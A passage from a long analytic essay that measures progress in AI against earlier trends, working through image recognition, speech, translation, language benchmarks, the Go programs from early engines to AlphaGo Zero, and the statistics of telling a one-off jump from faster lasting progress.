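In object detection, which the competition introduced in 2013, a program has to find every object of 200 kinds. The score, mean average precision, rises as the program finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. The 2013 winner relied on hand-designed colour features, used a neural network only to rescore the results, and reached 22.6%. OverFeat, which used convolutional networks throughout, reached 19.4% even with outside training data. A year later a deep learning system reached 43.9%, nearly double the winning score from 2013. Russakovsky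 and colleagues estimated that larger training sets and outside data had each contributed only about one to four points of that rise.

### Handwritten digits and the February plots

Results on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, go back further than those on ImageNet, but they don't cover a period before deep learning, because the best programs of 1998 were already convolutional networks. In Constantin's figures, those networks misread 0.7 to 0.8% of the digits. The lowest error rate fell to 0.4% within five years, 0.39% within ten, 0.23% within fifteen and 0.21% by the time she wrote.

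Progress on MNIST slowed on the log scale as well. The log of the error rate fell by 0.14 a year as the rate went from 0.8% to 0.4% over five years, but by only about 0.05 a year during the later fall to 0.21%. This slowdown is probably saturation of the test, since a program with a 0.21% error rate misreads 21 digits in every 10,000, and some of those may be illegible to anyone. The MNIST results also show that deep learning has no characteristic speed, because convolutional networks improved by 0.40 a year on photographs and by a small fraction of that on digits, partly during the same years.

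In February 2017, Constantin used a crowdsourced list of papers and dates to plot results on six image tests, including MNIST. Log error rose over time on the other five, and perhaps on MNIST too. She expected the steady gains to continue for a while, but not to speed up.

The last ImageNet competition, held later that year, provides a small test of her forecast. Its gain of 0.28 was above 2016's but below the average since AlexNet, so progress continued without speeding up. The organisers then ended the competition, which, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), had essentially served its purpose with the winning error under 2.5%. Researchers kept using the photographs, and the AI Index noted in 2019 that they were still reporting gradual improvements, some with additional training data.

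### Conversational speech

The error rate for speech recognition is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a correct transcript.

Constantin writes that speech recognition was improving rapidly before deep learning, but that the error rate on conversational speech had levelled off at well over 10% of words. (She writes "accuracy rate", but must mean the error rate.) Speech programs then used hidden Markov models, which represent speech as a sequence of sounds, to find the sequence most likely to have produced the recording. In 2011 researchers combined these models with deep neural networks, which replaced the earlier method of estimating which sound each short slice of the recording contains. Constantin calls the resulting improvement a discontinuity. By 2016 Microsoft had reached a word error rate of 6.3% on Switchboard, a standard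 collection of telephone conversations.

The plateau makes speech a clearer case than ImageNet. If progress on conversational speech had really stopped, the earlier rate was about zero, so any lasting improvement after 2011 is a change in the rate. A fall from 10% to 6.3% would be a reduction of 0.46 in log error, or 0.09 a year over five years, and the true figure must be higher because the plateau was well above 10%. The older methods caused the plateau, not the test, since deep learning later reduced errors on the same kind of material.

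When the earlier rate of improvement is near zero, however, the size of the jump in years means very little, because it depends heavily on the estimate of that rate. A jump of 0.2 in log error equals two years of progress if the earlier rate was 0.10 a year, and twenty years if it was 0.01.

The share of the gain that came at once is less certain. Constantin also cites steady improvement in Nuance's dictation software, which she thought was plausibly exponential, and even faster progress by the Chinese company Baidu in recognising Mandarin. Dictation, Mandarin and English telephone calls differ in difficulty, so their results can't be joined into one series. The results all show continued progress after the jump of 2011, but they don't give a common rate.

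In January 2017, Constantin wrote that speech programs were still far from human accuracy. By the end of the year, according to the AI Index, Microsoft and IBM had both come close to it on Switchboard. This result applies only to the limited type of conversation in Switchboard. The test also has little room left to measure further progress, because its reference transcripts are made by people, who disagree about what a speaker said.

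### Translation and BLEU

The usual measure for machine translation is BLEU, which scores a program's output from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a human translation of the same text (the reference). The score is an average of the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the output that also occur in the reference, lowered if the output is too short.

BLEU scores a translation by the wording it shares with a reference translation, so a correct translation can score lower than a wrong one. Suppose the reference is "The meeting was postponed until Monday". "They put the meeting off to Monday" is correct, but only three of its seven words and one of its six word pairs match. "The meeting was not postponed until Monday" reverses the meaning, yet six of its seven words and four of its six pairs match. Over thousands of sentences, such errors partly cancel out, but a system that moves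 away from literal, predictable wording can still improve a great deal in readers' judgment and gain little in BLEU.

BLEU scores may have understated the improvement in 2016, when Google replaced its translation system with one based on neural networks. Constantin reports that the new system scored 0.404 from English to French and 0.263 from English to German. These scores looked ordinary because the Latvian company Tilde had reached 0.25 to 0.45 in 2012, but human raters judged the neural translations 60 to 87% better.

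A more basic problem than the choice of measure is that the figures in her comparison come from different tests, and BLEU scores depend on the languages and the text. Between 2008 and 2012, before neural systems played any part, the best score she lists for Arabic to English fell from 0.48 to 0.40, while the best for Chinese to English rose only from 0.30 to 0.32. The later Arabic test was probably harder, since translation is unlikely to have become that much worse in four years. Scores that vary this much for reasons unrelated to the programs can't establish a trend before 2016, so they can't show whether Google's system was above that trend.

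The human ratings compare two systems at one moment. They are good evidence of a large improvement, but without human ratings from earlier years, nobody can say how many years of ordinary progress it was worth. Constantin's verdict that the effect on translation was unclear fairly describes these data.

Later results suggest that the human raters had noticed something BLEU did not capture. In 2018 a Microsoft system translated Chinese news stories into English at a level that the AI Index lists as human quality. It also tracked commercial translation programs from May 2017 to June 2019, using another measure of distance from a human reference. Chinese to English improved fastest, followed by English to German and Russian to English. Companies were introducing their newest neural designs for popular languages first, while rarer languages might still depend on the older phrase-based method.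 Comparing the two groups would overstate what the new designs added, because popular languages also attract more investment in data, which the AI Index gives as the main reason for the differences between languages.

### Question answering and paraphrase

For language tasks other than translation, Constantin used records from the wiki of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Scores for picking the sentences that answer a question rose steadily, apart from a jump around 2006, and the first neural networks applied to the task, in 2014, did not change the trend. Scores for deciding whether two passages say the same thing in different words had also risen steadily for a decade. The best result on that task came from matrix factorization, an older technique that summarises a large table of word counts with a few underlying patterns.

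Her conclusion that deep learning had brought no jump in language was accurate for the first two or three years of neural networks in these tasks. As a guide to what deep learning could do with language, it was soon out of date. Researchers had begun to train networks in two stages. In the first stage, called pretraining, a network learns general patterns from a very large amount of ordinary text, for instance by filling in missing words. In the second, it gets a smaller number of examples of a particular task. From 2018 on, the leading systems of this kind used the transformer, a network design that relates every word in a passage to every other. The AI Index recorded the results:

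| Test | What it asks | Starting point | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1 | Find the answer to a question in a passage from Wikipedia | 67 in August 2016 | 95 in May 2019 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The same, but some questions have no answer | 62 in May 2018 | 90 in June 2019 |
| GLUE | Nine tasks on sentences or pairs of sentences | Released in May 2018 | Above non-expert humans in June 2019 |
| SuperGLUE | A more difficult successor to GLUE | Released in May 2019 | 88.9 within five months, against 89.8 for humans |

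The SQuAD scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit when a program's answer overlaps with the correct one. If the points short of 100 are counted as error, the error on SQuAD 1.1 fell from 33 to 5 in 33 months, a drop in log error of 0.69 a year. On SQuAD 2.0 it fell from 38 to 10 in 13 months, or 1.2 a year. The largest drop in log error on ImageNet in a single year was 0.62.

Some of this speed comes from the tests being new. Teams make quick gains while adapting their programs to a new format, and SQuAD 2.0 includes all of SQuAD 1.1's more than 100,000 questions, so researchers started with systems that could already handle many of them. The AI Index warns that high scores can also come from statistical patterns in the questions that have little to do with understanding.

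More importantly, none of the four tests has a record from before deep learning, a weakness they share with the Atari scores. They connect to the older trend only indirectly. Pretrained networks passed the non-expert human average on GLUE, and three of its nine tasks concern similarity and paraphrase, the kind of task where Constantin had found no benefit from deep learning. Sam Bowman of New York University, whose group developed GLUE and SuperGLUE, told the AI Index that researchers were now solving difficult tests "just about as fast as we can dream them up". He didn't think the field had ever been in that position before, although he insisted that it had not yet solved language understanding. Bowman was giving a judgment, not a measured rate, but he had to replace one of his own tests after a year. His judgment and the scores together make a speed-up in language after 2018 very likely,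 though its size can't be estimated.

Object detection had gone through a similar sequence in 2013 and 2014, but faster. In both cases researchers needed time to find a form of deep learning that suited the task, so performance can change several years after they first try neural networks. If a trend stays straight for two or three years after adoption, as it did in question answering, that is weak evidence that it will stay straight.

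Constantin tentatively suggested that the fields differed because deep learning might be best suited to sensory data, such as images and sound, and might have limits with the symbols and concepts of language. The results on GLUE and SuperGLUE are strong evidence against this. Text is as symbolic as any data that programs work with, and pretrained networks came close to the human score on a new language test within five months.

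Progress still varied by task in 2019. In visual question answering, where a program answers questions about a picture, accuracy rose by 2.85 points that year to 75.28%, which lowered log error by only about 0.11. On the Omniglot challenge, in which a program learns a new handwritten character from a single example, Bayesian program learning, a conventional method, still outperformed neural networks on the original version of the test. Both tasks involve images, so whether a task is perceptual or symbolic doesn't predict where deep learning will be slow.

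Tests like GLUE are little use for fitting a trend line to later language models, because scores approach the maximum after about a year. Measuring those models over longer periods requires indices that combine many tests of different difficulty.

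## Go programs before AlphaGo, AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Programs had played Go for decades before deep learning arrived, and they were still well below the best humans, so their ratings had room to rise. The recent language tests lack both this long record and this room for improvement. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives a figure of about 250 legal moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, and a game length of about 150 moves. No program can search through that many continuations, and researchers had doubted that a program could even judge who was ahead in an unfinished game.

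### Ranks and early programs

Amateur ranks run from 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to about 7 dan. Professionals have a separate dan scale. A stronger player can give a weaker one free stones at the start, roughly one for each rank between them, so handicap games against humans give an estimate of a program's rank.

Early estimates of Go programs' strength are few and unreliable. Grace (2020) reports in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that Albert Zobrist wrote the first Go program in 1968 and that programs played better than human beginners by 1987. She repeats a warning from David Fotland, who wrote a leading program, that the data are poor for the years before programs played on KGS, a public Go server. Programs rarely entered human tournaments, so they had no ratings.

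The estimates from those years also contradict each other. A 1983 article put the best programs at 20 kyu, and programs on another public server in 2003 ranked between 20 and 15 kyu, which would mean almost no progress in twenty years despite faster computers. Yet GNU Go, which used the methods of that period, was later ranked 5 kyu on KGS. Servers award ranks differently, and a human who knows a program's weaknesses can beat it even after giving it an enormous handicap. In 1998 strong players were still beating programs after giving them 25 to 30 stones. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* leaves out games with handicaps of 18 stones or more, but it can't correct for differences in hardware, which ranges from laptops with two processor cores to AlphaGo's 1,202 processors.

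In 2006 programmers developed Monte Carlo tree search, a way around the problem of judging positions. The program finishes the game thousands of times with partly random moves and counts how often each side wins. It stores the moves it has tried in a tree and spends more of its simulated games on the moves that have been winning, so its estimates become most accurate for the most promising moves. Pachi, the strongest open-source program before AlphaGo, ran 100,000 simulations per move.

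Programs using this method improved quickly and then stalled. Zen, a commercial program, reached 5 dan on KGS in 2011, and a forum thread from March 2012, *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, discusses the rise to 6 dan. In 2015, the highest rank held by Zen and its rival Crazy Stone was still 6 dan, a strong amateur level. Wikipedia's *Computer Go* describes a match without a handicap between Crazy Stone and the 6-dan amateur Franz-Josef Dickhut, the strongest player who had yet agreed to such a match. Dickhut won the match, although Crazy Stone won the first game by 1.5 points.

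The AlphaGo paper makes it possible to convert these ranks into Elo points. Silver, Huang and colleagues ran a tournament in which GNU Go came out at 431 and Crazy Stone at 1929. The two programs are ten KGS ranks apart, so a rank is worth about 150 points. If GNU Go's rank is a fair guide to the level of 2006, the rates of progress were:

| Period | Change in best rank | Elo points per year |
|---|---|---|
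| 2006–2011 | 5 kyu to 5 dan | 270 |
| 2011–2015 | 5 dan to 6 dan | 38 |
| 2006–2015 | 5 kyu to 6 dan | 166 |

These rates are rough, because KGS ranks are whole numbers and the program versions that earned them may differ from those in the tournament. But even rough rates are enough to show that Go programs did not improve linearly before deep learning. They improved quickly after one new method and then barely improved, much like conversational speech recognition before 2011.

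### The neural programs of 2015 and AlphaGo

Several groups had trained neural networks to predict the moves of strong players. The best earlier network that played without any search won 11% of its games against Pachi. Programmers got much better results by combining such networks with tree search. Miles Brundage reports in his article for the Future of Life Institute that Facebook's Darkforest reached a solid 5 dan, two or three ranks higher than a few months earlier. He adds that an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016, reportedly thanks to neural networks. So the plateau was ending before DeepMind announced AlphaGo at the end of that month, though these programs had gained only about one rank over the old record.

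AlphaGo combined tree search with two networks. The policy network assigned a probability to each possible move. DeepMind trained it on about 30 million positions from games on the KGS Go server, and it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best network from any other group. DeepMind then improved a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself. The copy's games were used to train the value network, which estimated the chance of winning from a given position. During a game, the policy network directed the search towards promising moves. To evaluate a position, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast simulated game.

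Silver, Huang and colleagues removed these components one at a time, keeping the machine and the five seconds per move the same:

| Version of AlphaGo on one machine | Elo |
|---|---|
| Complete | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without simulated games | 2177 |
| Policy network alone, without search | 1517 |
| Search and simulated games, without either network | 1457 |

Without its networks, AlphaGo was a mediocre conventional program, rated more than 450 points below Crazy Stone. The networks added over 1,400 points. The complete single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other programs. A version running on many machines, rated 3140, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, though Fan Hui won two of five informal games at a faster pace. In March 2016 an improved AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

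### Was AlphaGo a decade early?

Silver, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind wrote that people had believed a Go program's win over a professional was at least a decade away. In January 2016, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, cited this as a break of at least a decade from the trend in computer Go. But the DeepMind team was reporting what people had expected, and nobody had fitted a trend line to obtain the figure of a decade.

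Brundage doubted that experts had ever agreed on this expectation. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, had given a similar estimate in *Wired*, but Brundage knew of no careful survey. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, had told him that superhuman Go would take five years at most.

Brundage argued mainly that AlphaGo differed from earlier programs in much more than its algorithms. A team of 15 to 20 people developed it, while one or two worked on Darkforest. AlphaGo also learned from a large collection of human games and ran on far more hardware than its rivals. He proposed tracking the results of small teams with modest computers separately from those of large teams with huge ones, since comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes the two. Constantin reached a similar conclusion in January 2017.

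The case for hardware rests on a test in which DeepMind ran AlphaGo with different numbers of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run its networks. Brundage pointed out that hardware alone moved AlphaGo from about 2200 to well over 3000, from amateur to professional strength, and that with a single GPU it was only slightly better than Crazy Stone. The full results tell against him, however:

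| GPUs | Ordinary processors | Elo | Gain per doubling of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 2181 | – |
| 2 | 48 | 2738 | 557 |
| 4 | 48 | 2850 | 112 |
| 8 | 48 | 2890 | 40 |
| 64 | 428 | 2937 | 16 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 3140 | 139 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 3168 | 42 |

A second GPU raised the rating by 557 points, probably because one was too slow for 40 parallel searches. With two GPUs, AlphaGo was about 800 points above Crazy Stone, even though AlphaGo had two seconds per move in this test and Crazy Stone had five in the tournament. Going from 8 GPUs to the 176 used against Fan Hui added only 250 points, or about 56 per doubling. The cluster therefore accounts for about a fifth of AlphaGo's 1,211-point lead over Crazy Stone, and one machine with two GPUs was enough for most of the rest.

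Even two GPUs could be counted as extra hardware, since Crazy Stone used none, but their contribution counts as part of deep learning's effect because a conventional Go program had little use for them. Brundage's points about data and team size are harder to test. The human games were surely important to the first AlphaGo. A team of twenty would probably have improved a conventional program too, though there is no sign in the record from 2012 to 2015 that the gain would have been close to 1,000 points.

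Brundage also cited a 2011 forecast by the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years. Writing just before the match with Lee Sedol, Brundage called this one year off. Grace dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, which would make it two years off. Yamashita's forecast looks like strong evidence that AlphaGo was on trend.

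But conventional programs fell below Yamashita's line. At the 2006–2011 rate, the best program would have reached about 2930 by October 2015, a thousand points above Crazy Stone's actual rating. The older methods were almost four years behind, and AlphaGo made up the whole deficit at once and slightly more. Brundage acknowledged the slowdown and granted that anyone repeating the calculation in 2015 would probably have revised the date. The forecast came close even though progress was not steady, because AlphaGo's jump happened to offset the slowdown.

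### How AlphaGo Zero works

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. The versions that beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol had two separate networks, but AlphaGo Zero has one network with two outputs. Given a position s, the network f with weights θ calculates

(p, v) = f_θ(s),

where p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is an estimate of the result, between −1 for a certain loss and +1 for a certain win. The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are worthless. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how the program improves them by playing against itself:

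1. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations from the current position. A simulation moves down the tree of positions, at each step choosing the move a with the highest value of Q(s,a) + U(s,a). Q is the average evaluation of the positions that followed the move in earlier simulations. U is a bonus proportional to P(s,a)/(1 + N(s,a)), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The bonus makes the search try moves that the network favours and moves that it has neglected.
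2. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it once. The program adds the position to the tree and includes v in the averages for all the moves that led there. It plays no simulated games to the end.
3. The number of visits to each move determines a new list of probabilities, π, and the program uses π to choose its move. If the network gave a move a probability of 10% and the search spent half its visits on it, the probability in π is 50%.
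4. At the end of the game, the program records the result z, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move in each position.
5. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss l = (z − v)² − Σ π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖². The first term brings v closer to the actual result and the second brings p closer to the search's probabilities. The third keeps the weights small.

The search supplies the training targets because it usually chooses better moves than the network does on its own. The network learns to predict the moves the search chooses, and the next search, starting from better predictions, finds even better moves. To avoid switching to a weaker network, DeepMind tested each new network in 400 games against the best one so far and adopted it only if it won more than 55% of them.

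The rules of Go determine who won each game, which keeps this process from producing nonsense. The only other knowledge of Go built into the program is the symmetry of the board and a network design suited to a grid. After 36 hours of training, it was better than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained an identical network on human games. That network was better at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero surpassed it at playing within a day.

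The program needed a lot of computing power despite these short training times. It played 4.9 million games in its first three days. If a game lasts 200 moves and each search takes the stated 0.4 seconds, about 1,500 games must have been running at any moment.

### The AlphaGo versions against the earlier trend

DeepMind rated its programs in a tournament with five seconds per move. The smaller AlphaGo Zero, from the three-day run, did not take part.

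| Version | Date | Hardware used in play | Training | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 GPUs | About a month on 50 GPUs | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs | Several months | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs | – | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 3 days, 4.9 million games | – |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 40 days, 29 million games | 5185 |

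A TPU (tensor processing unit) is a chip Google designed for neural networks. AlphaGo Master beat top professionals 60–0 online in January 2017 and, according to DeepMind (2017), also beat Ke Jie that May. It used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games and it kept some hand-written features.

Two lines extend the earlier trend for comparison with these ratings. The long line starts from Crazy Stone's rating in 2015 and rises 166 points a year. The steep line starts from the 5-dan level of mid-2011 and rises 270 points a year, the 2006–2011 rate, as if there had been no stall.

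| Version | Years ahead of the long line | Years ahead of the steep line |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 7.3 | 0.8 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 10.5 | 2.6 |
| AlphaGo Master | 16.4 | 5.9 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 17.6 | 6.4 |

Whether the first AlphaGo was far ahead of the trend depends on which trend line is used. It was seven years early by the average rate of the previous nine years, which is close to the claimed decade, but less than a year early by the line most favorable to Brundage and Yamashita. Later versions improved much faster than either line predicts. From October 2015 to October 2017, the best rating rose by 2,041 points, or about 1,000 a year, nearly four times the faster of the two earlier rates.

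More hardware during play can't explain this rise, because the later versions used less of it. Andy Okun reported that at the match in May 2017, DeepMind's David Silver said the program facing Ke Jie needed a tenth of the computation of AlphaGo Lee. Much of the gain came from the network's design, including an advance taken from image recognition. When DeepMind trained different designs on the same games, switching to a residual network, the type that had won the ImageNet competition in 2015, added over 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more.

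### How far to trust the ratings

The strongest program in the series had two well-known match results, both from games with two hours per player. The larger AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Solving the Elo formula for the difference in ratings gives

D = 400 × log10(89/11) ≈ 363 points.

The published ratings differ by 5185 − 4858 = 327 points, which corresponds to 87 wins in 100. That difference is well within the margin of error of the estimate from the hundred-game match, about 250 to 475 points, even though the match used two-hour games and the ratings came from games with five-second moves.

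The smaller AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. The formula gives no finite rating difference for this score, because it requires dividing by zero, but the score does suggest a minimum. A program with a 97% chance of winning each game would have about a one-in-twenty chance of winning a hundred in a row, so AlphaGo Zero was probably at least 600 points stronger. A lead of 800 or 1,500 points would also fit the score, so the match is a poor measure of how much progress DeepMind had made, although it is the result given in the paper's summary. The closer match against Master is much more informative, and it shows that AlphaGo Zero was a fairly small step beyond a program that was already playing in public nine months earlier.

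Lopsided results make all the larger gaps uncertain. Under the Elo formula, one loss in 495 games gives a lead of 1,077 points, and a second loss would have reduced it to 957. The Elo model also fits these games imperfectly. In the 2016 tournament, Crazy Stone with four handicap stones was rated 364 points below AlphaGo, so AlphaGo should have won 89% of their games, but it won 77%. Against Zen with the same handicap, it should have won 94% but won 86%. Both shortfalls are larger than chance would easily explain, and they suggest that the scale exaggerates AlphaGo's lead.

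Another problem with AlphaGo's ratings is that most of its opponents were other versions of AlphaGo. Successive versions play in similar ways and share weaknesses, so a slightly better version may beat its predecessor far more often than it would beat an unrelated player of the same strength. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues call this self-play bias. They included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation to avoid unrealistically high ratings. But those matches had only ten and five games, respectively, and they constrain the ratings of the two oldest versions far better than those of the two newest.

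The results against humans can serve as a separate check:

- AlphaGo Fan won eight of its ten games against Fan Hui, whose rating was 2908. That score implies a rating of about 3150.
- AlphaGo Lee won four of five against Lee Sedol, whom Brundage put at around 3500. That implies about 3740.
- AlphaGo Master's 60–0 record implies a lead of at least 500 points over its opponents. If they averaged 3400, it was at least 3900.

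By this estimate, the best program gained at least 750 points in fifteen months, or about 600 a year. The margins of error are wide because the matches were short, but the rate is more than twice that of 2006–2011. Because the estimate doesn't use games between versions of AlphaGo, it shows acceleration even if self-play bias inflated the published ratings by several hundred points, as it may well have.

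Go is therefore strong evidence against the claim that deep learning left the trend unchanged everywhere. The ratings use a scale chosen long before, the older methods had nearly stalled, and performance rose sharply when neural networks arrived. Go also counts against Constantin's more modest view that deep learning had brought no clear jump in strategy games by January 2017. Her caution about hardware would have been reasonable if the only evidence had been AlphaGo Fan on its large cluster, but the same paper included results with two GPUs.

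### Go programs since 2017

The AlphaGo series is too short to show whether the rate of improvement rose lastingly or whether ratings made a single large jump over two years, though its last steps look more like a single jump. The best rating rose by 595 points in the five months from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Lee and by 1,119 in the ten months from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master, but by only 327 in the nine months from AlphaGo Master to AlphaGo Zero. That last gain is about 440 points a year, which is faster than anything before AlphaGo but only a third of the rate over the previous ten months.

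No one has extended the series on the same scale. DeepMind's paper on AlphaZero, the more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, compares AlphaZero's strength in Go only with AlphaGo Lee and the three-day AlphaGo Zero (Silver, 2018), so it doesn't show how much AlphaZero improved on the program rated 5185. DeepMind also did not release AlphaGo Zero, so outside programs can't play against it to get a comparable rating.

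*ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes Facebook's open reimplementation of the method, found that doubling the number of simulations per move still added about 200 rating points even to the fully trained program. The program must therefore have been well short of perfect play, whereas in chess a ceiling may be holding ratings down. Regan estimated that AlphaGo Zero was over 1,500 rating points above the best humans, a lead similar to AlphaZero's in shogi. Draws don't compress Go ratings as they do chess ratings, because the second player in Go usually gets extra points that include a half (7.5 in AlphaGo's games), which prevents ties.

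Programs with far smaller budgets also improved. Some time after the first AlphaGo match, a forum member reported that Zen had beaten a 6-dan professional with a two-stone handicap, a first for a commercial program (Uberdude, in *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*). The record for modest hardware, which Brundage treats separately, was therefore also rising, though it was some way behind DeepMind's.

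For the years after that, the obvious source of ratings is the Computer Go Server (CGOS), where programs of all kinds play each other. In January 2021, Coulom wrote in the mailing-list thread *CGOS source on github* (2021) that another participant's recalculation of the ratings had fixed nothing and that the Elo model seemed "too wrong for this data". David Wu, who wrote KataGo, the leading open-source program, replied that there were major nonlinearities between different programs. If A beats B more easily than their results against C would suggest, a single number per program can't represent this, and such errors accumulate along the chain of opponents that connects a program of 2010 to one of 2020. KataGo's own ratings come mostly from games between its successive networks, so they have the same self-play bias as DeepMind's. We can use them to tell that KataGo kept improving, but not whether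 it improved faster or more slowly than Go programs did before 2015.

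## What one result can show about a trend

Comparable Go ratings end with AlphaGo Zero, so they show a large gain but not what happened afterward. Readers face the same limit when a surprising record is first announced. They can easily calculate how far it is from the old trend line, but later progress could still follow several very different paths.

### Three hypotheses and one new record

A record far above the trend line can be

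- an early arrival, in which the field has reached a level it would have reached anyway some years later, perhaps because one company spent several years' worth of money at once, and progress stalls until the old trend line catches up;
- a level shift, after which progress continues at the old rate from the new height;
- a slope change, in which the jump is the start of faster progress.

In an invented field, the record rises by exactly 100 points a year, from 100 in year 1 to 1,000 in year 10. The trend line gives 1,100 for year 11, but a new system scores 1,700. That is 600 points above the line, a discontinuity of six years at the earlier rate of progress.

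An obvious next step is to fit a new line to all eleven records. The usual method, least squares, chooses the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible. Its slope is

b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²,

where t̄ and ȳ are the averages of the years and the scores. With eleven years, t̄ is 6 and the denominator is 110. The extra 600 points in year 11 therefore raise the slope by 600 × (11 − 6)/110, or about 27, from 100 to about 127 points a year.

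It is tempting to conclude that the field has sped up by 27%, but none of the three hypotheses implies a rate of 127. The new line passes 409 points below the new record and gives 1,418 for year 12, which is less than the field has already achieved. Since a record can't fall, the fitted line will be wrong about the next year whatever happens. The later records decide between the hypotheses:

| Year | Early arrival, then stall | Level shift | Level shift, then 200 a year | 700 a year from year 10 |
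|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1,700 | 1,700 | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| 12 | 1,700 | 1,800 | 1,900 | 2,400 |
| 13 | 1,700 | 1,900 | 2,100 | 3,100 |
| 17 | 1,700 | 2,300 | 2,900 | 5,900 |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2,600 | 3,500 | 8,000 |

The last two columns both show slope changes. In one, the new technique brings a jump and a faster rate. In the other, there is no jump, and the 600 extra points come from the first year of much faster progress.

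If the change happens in year 10, the formula for a level shift of c and a slope change of d gives c + d = 600 for the record of year 11. Many pairs of values satisfy this equation, including a shift of 600 with no change in slope and a slope change of 600 with no shift. The record of year 12, y₁₂, gives a second equation, c + 2d = y₁₂ − 1,200, and subtracting the first gives d = y₁₂ − 1,800. A score of 1,800 in year 12 therefore means that the old rate has resumed, 1,900 that it has doubled, and 1,700 that progress has stopped for the time being.

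Researchers who study the effects of policies have the same problem, and they handle it with a method called interrupted time series analysis. They fit a line to the measurements before the event, extend it, and compare the later measurements with it. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* uses the same formula, with separate terms for the change in level and the change in slope. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, which deals with learning losses from school closures, says the method needs at least two measurements on each side of the event, because a single point has no slope. An analyst can use fewer by leaving out one of the two terms, but *Effect size quantification for interrupted time series analysis* explains that this choice expresses a prior assumption about what the event does. In the invented field, an analyst who rules out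 a change in slope will report a shift in level of 600 points, while one who rules out a shift will report a rate of 700 points a year, and both results fit the data perfectly.

Two measurements are enough only in a field without noise. If records scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of 100 points, the gain from one year to the next has a standard deviation of about 141, and the year 12 record alone can't distinguish rates of 0, 100 and 200 points a year. It takes at least four records from year 11 onwards to put rates of 100 and 200 two standard errors apart. Waiting longer doesn't help if the analyst keeps fitting one line to all the records. After a pure level shift, a single line through the first twenty records has a slope of 145, although the field improved by 100 points a year before and after the shift.

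Errors in measuring the new system add to the scatter. The research organisation METR scores AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's paper on the method, writes in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that the historical error bars are about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. He also writes that these lengths had grown about sixfold in nine months, which means doubling every three and a half months. An error of a factor of two is then equal to three and a half months of progress, so a model that seems that far ahead of the trend may be exactly on it.

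### Leverage

Statisticians call the pull of a single point on a fitted line its leverage:

h = 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(t − t̄)².

In the example, year 11 has a leverage of 0.32, so the 600 extra points raise the line by 191 points in that year. Year 6, in the middle, has a leverage of 0.09, and an unusually high score there would raise the whole line slightly without changing its slope. An unusually high score therefore steepens a trend while it is the latest point, stops affecting the slope once there is as much data after it as before it, and flattens any trend that begins with it.

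AlphaGo Zero has had the first and the last of these effects in studies of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. It made growth look very fast when it was near the end of the series, and very slow when later growth was measured from it. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) put the increase between those two systems at 300,000-fold, which is about 18 doublings in 61 months, or one every 3.4 months. According to *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's researchers found the same doubling time using all 15 of their systems, so a line drawn straight from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero would have given the same result. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov extended the data and found a doubling time of more than two years for 2018 to 2020. The largest system of 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3, had needed only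 1.5 times as much training compute as AlphaGo Zero.

Sevilla and colleagues tested this dependence directly. They took the systems from 2016 to 2022 that had each set a record for training compute and fitted a trend with and without AlphaGo Zero and its predecessor AlphaGo Master. The slopes are in powers of ten per year:

| Record-setting systems, 2016–2022 | Number | Slope | 95% interval | R² |
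|---|---|---|---|---|
| With both AlphaGo systems | 7 | 0.4 | 0.3 to 1.6 | 0.66 |
| Without them | 9 | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.93 |

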